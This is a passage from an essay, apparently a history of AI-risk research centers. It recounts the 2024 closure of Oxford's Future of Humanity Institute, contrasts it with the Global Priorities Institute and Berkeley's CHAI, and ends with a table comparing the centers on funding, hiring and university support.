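FHI's senior staff looked for solutions throughout these years. They discussed keeping Bostrom as head of research and hiring a chief executive to handle management, which would have addressed Cotton-Barratt's main complaint. FHI also held talks with the physics department about moving there, but the plan failed, and staff suspected that the philosophers had sabotaged it. Ough offers no evidence for this, and the physics department could have turned FHI down to avoid its long-running administrative disputes.

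In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on April 16. In its farewell message, quoted in part in BioEdge's *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, the institute wrote that governments and leading AI companies were now working on topics that once had to "eke out a precarious existence at the margins of a single philosophy department".

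Oxford gave little explanation for closing FHI. In a statement to Ough, it wrote that "we regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that it had decided on the closure after doing so. A spokesperson told Cherwell that the decision had been difficult and thanked the researchers. Bostrom reports a more specific reason, that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. FHI had lost the administrators who used to do most of its paperwork, so more of what remained would have fallen to the faculty, even though the institute was by then far smaller than at its peak.

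### Whose fault it was

Sandberg calls FHI's last years a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In his account, FHI had money, talented applicants and projects that governments wanted, but its host prevented it from using them. This is convincing for the period after 2020, when FHI could do little to help itself. Few research groups could survive long without the right to hire or raise money. Oxford has never publicly explained why it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising.

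The critics have the better case for the earlier years. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Bostrom fought over a great many small matters, from fonts to procedures that would not have affected anyone's research. These fights used up FHI's and the faculty's time, as well as the goodwill FHI needed for things that mattered. Cotton-Barratt had made a similar complaint from inside the institute. The former employee who joined in 2021 also cited a lack of management, support and strategy as reasons for leaving.

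Sandberg concedes much of this. "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality", he writes, and he admits that FHI several times made "serious missteps" because it misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. He advises anyone founding a similar institute to find friendly local people who can translate between the two cultures. His admission is significant because he was a loyal member of staff and otherwise writes about the institute with pride.

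FHI seems to have caused much of the original friction, and the faculty then chose a remedy that made recovery almost impossible. Only the faculty has the facts needed to judge how reasonable that choice was, such as what FHI cost it each year, the warnings it gave FHI, and the findings of the 2022 review. Toby Ord may have given the fairest short verdict when he told colleagues at a farewell gathering that FHI's death had been "overdetermined".

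The Philosophy Faculty did not treat its other institute with links to effective altruism the same way, which counts against one popular explanation. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that Oxford had a "weird beef" with the movement, driven by personal grudges.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied how to do the most good, a central question in effective altruism. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Its staff included William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders and a friend of Bankman-Fried. GPI could hire when FHI could not, although the two belonged to the same faculty, had the same main donor and for a time used the same building.

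The founding director of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), Hilary Greaves, was an Oxford philosophy professor, so GPI started with the kind of senior ally FHI lacked. Its work was also much easier for philosophers to judge than FHI's, because it produced results a faculty might value, such as journal articles and good placements. The institute's *History of GPI* lists articles by its staff in *Ethics*, *Noûs*, the *Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. GPI also held 20 academic workshops, ran memorial lectures named after Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson, and prepared young economists who went on to Stanford, Chicago and MIT.

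GPI achieved this while studying strange subjects, including human extinction, infinite populations, the welfare of digital minds and how to design AI systems that let people shut them down. But several of its researchers argued against claims popular in the field. David Thorstad published "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" in *Philosophical Studies* and a paper on mistakes in the mathematics of existential risk in *Ethics*. Teruji Thomas wrote a working paper called "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow", a reply to FHI's paper on that bias. Outsiders could see from the titles alone that researchers did not have to share the founders' conclusions to work at GPI.

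GPI also found a better way to employ people from another discipline. The Faculty of Philosophy advertised a four-year post in partnership with the Department of Economics (Global Priorities Institute, *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*), so philosophers did not have to act as experts on economics. This suggests that the faculty's rules were more flexible than FHI's complaints imply, although the post was for an experienced postdoctoral researcher and does not prove that FHI could have hired a professor of machine learning this way. In 2022 Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, became GPI's director. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she acknowledged that her predecessor had built a community of academics in both subjects.

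Other differences between the two centers limit this comparison. GPI was 13 years younger than FHI and had no history of unpaid bills. Its staff could also see what happened to FHI and avoid it. One critic claimed that GPI could keep hiring only because a friendly foundation outside the university employed people on its behalf, though the former FHI employee believed that most or all of GPI's staff worked for Oxford.

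GPI's better relations with Oxford evidently helped it function, but they did not make it permanent. It closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years, and gave no reason in the history it left behind. It might have run out of money, lost key people or lost the faculty's support, and the announcement fits all of these equally well. GPI closed 15 months after FHI, which had lasted more than twice as long.

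Some of the work continues elsewhere in the university. Ord now studies AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which gave FHI its first funding. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, where FHI spent its early years, is now the Uehiro Oxford Institute. Its *Annual Report 2026* (2026) lists the Parfit lecture, once part of GPI's program, among the staff highlights. Oxford has kept individual scholars and events, but by August 2025 the Faculty of Philosophy no longer had either of the donor-funded institutes that had hosted them.

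### Berkeley and CHAI

Much less is known about how Berkeley's administrators have treated CHAI. Stuart Russell's progress reports and Open Philanthropy's grant pages describe research, students and money, and neither was a likely place to complain about the campus. Most of the evidence about FHI's quarrels came out because the institute was closing and its former staff wanted to explain why. CHAI is still open, so people have less reason to publish their grievances, and the lack of published complaints is only weak evidence of good relations.

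The record gives some reason to expect that CHAI met less friction at Berkeley than FHI did at Oxford. Russell had once chaired the department that housed his center, and presumably knew whom to ask for what. Berkeley accepted a second five-year grant for CHAI in 2021, when Oxford had stopped FHI from raising money. CHAI also consisted mostly of existing professors and regular doctoral students, whereas most of FHI's staff would not otherwise have been in the philosophy faculty. A department could therefore host much of CHAI's research without making many unusual appointments.

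None of this shows whether the department thought CHAI's overheads adequate, what conditions the campus attached to the center, or what its periodic reviews concluded, if it had any. Berkeley administrators may also have had many complaints that were never published.

### How the centers did on the five tests

| Test | FHI | CSER | CFI | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to exist | Had it for 19 years, then lost it | Passed | Passed | Passed |
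| Money | Ample, but its main academic grants were for other subjects | Mixed: donors paid, and its European application failed | Passed, with a large competitive grant | Mixed: one donor paid for most of it |
| Power to hire | Failed from 2020 | Passed, mostly with fixed-term posts | Probably passed | Needed it less, since its founders had posts |
| Acceptance by peers | Journals took its papers, but its own faculty seems to have thought little of it | Passed for its wider work, less clear for AI | Passed with the Leverhulme Trust's assessors | Passed at AI conferences |
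| A university that boasts of it or defends it | Oxford boasted in 2014 and closed it in 2024 | Cambridge boasted in 2021 | Cambridge publicized its grant | Little evidence |

The centers differed most in their power to hire. For years FHI met several of the other tests, with a bestselling book, ministers who wanted its advice and more money than it could spend. These advantages lost their value once it could not replace people who left. CSER had less money and a less famous research staff, but it kept enough people to continue its work.

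A university's boasts about a center turned out to be a poor guide to how it would treat that center under strain. Only Oxford has had to decide publicly what to do about a center whose founder was in disgrace. It investigated Bostrom, cleared him privately and within months let his staff's contracts expire. Cambridge has praised CSER generously but has not faced a comparable scandal, so it is unclear whether it would defend either of its centers.
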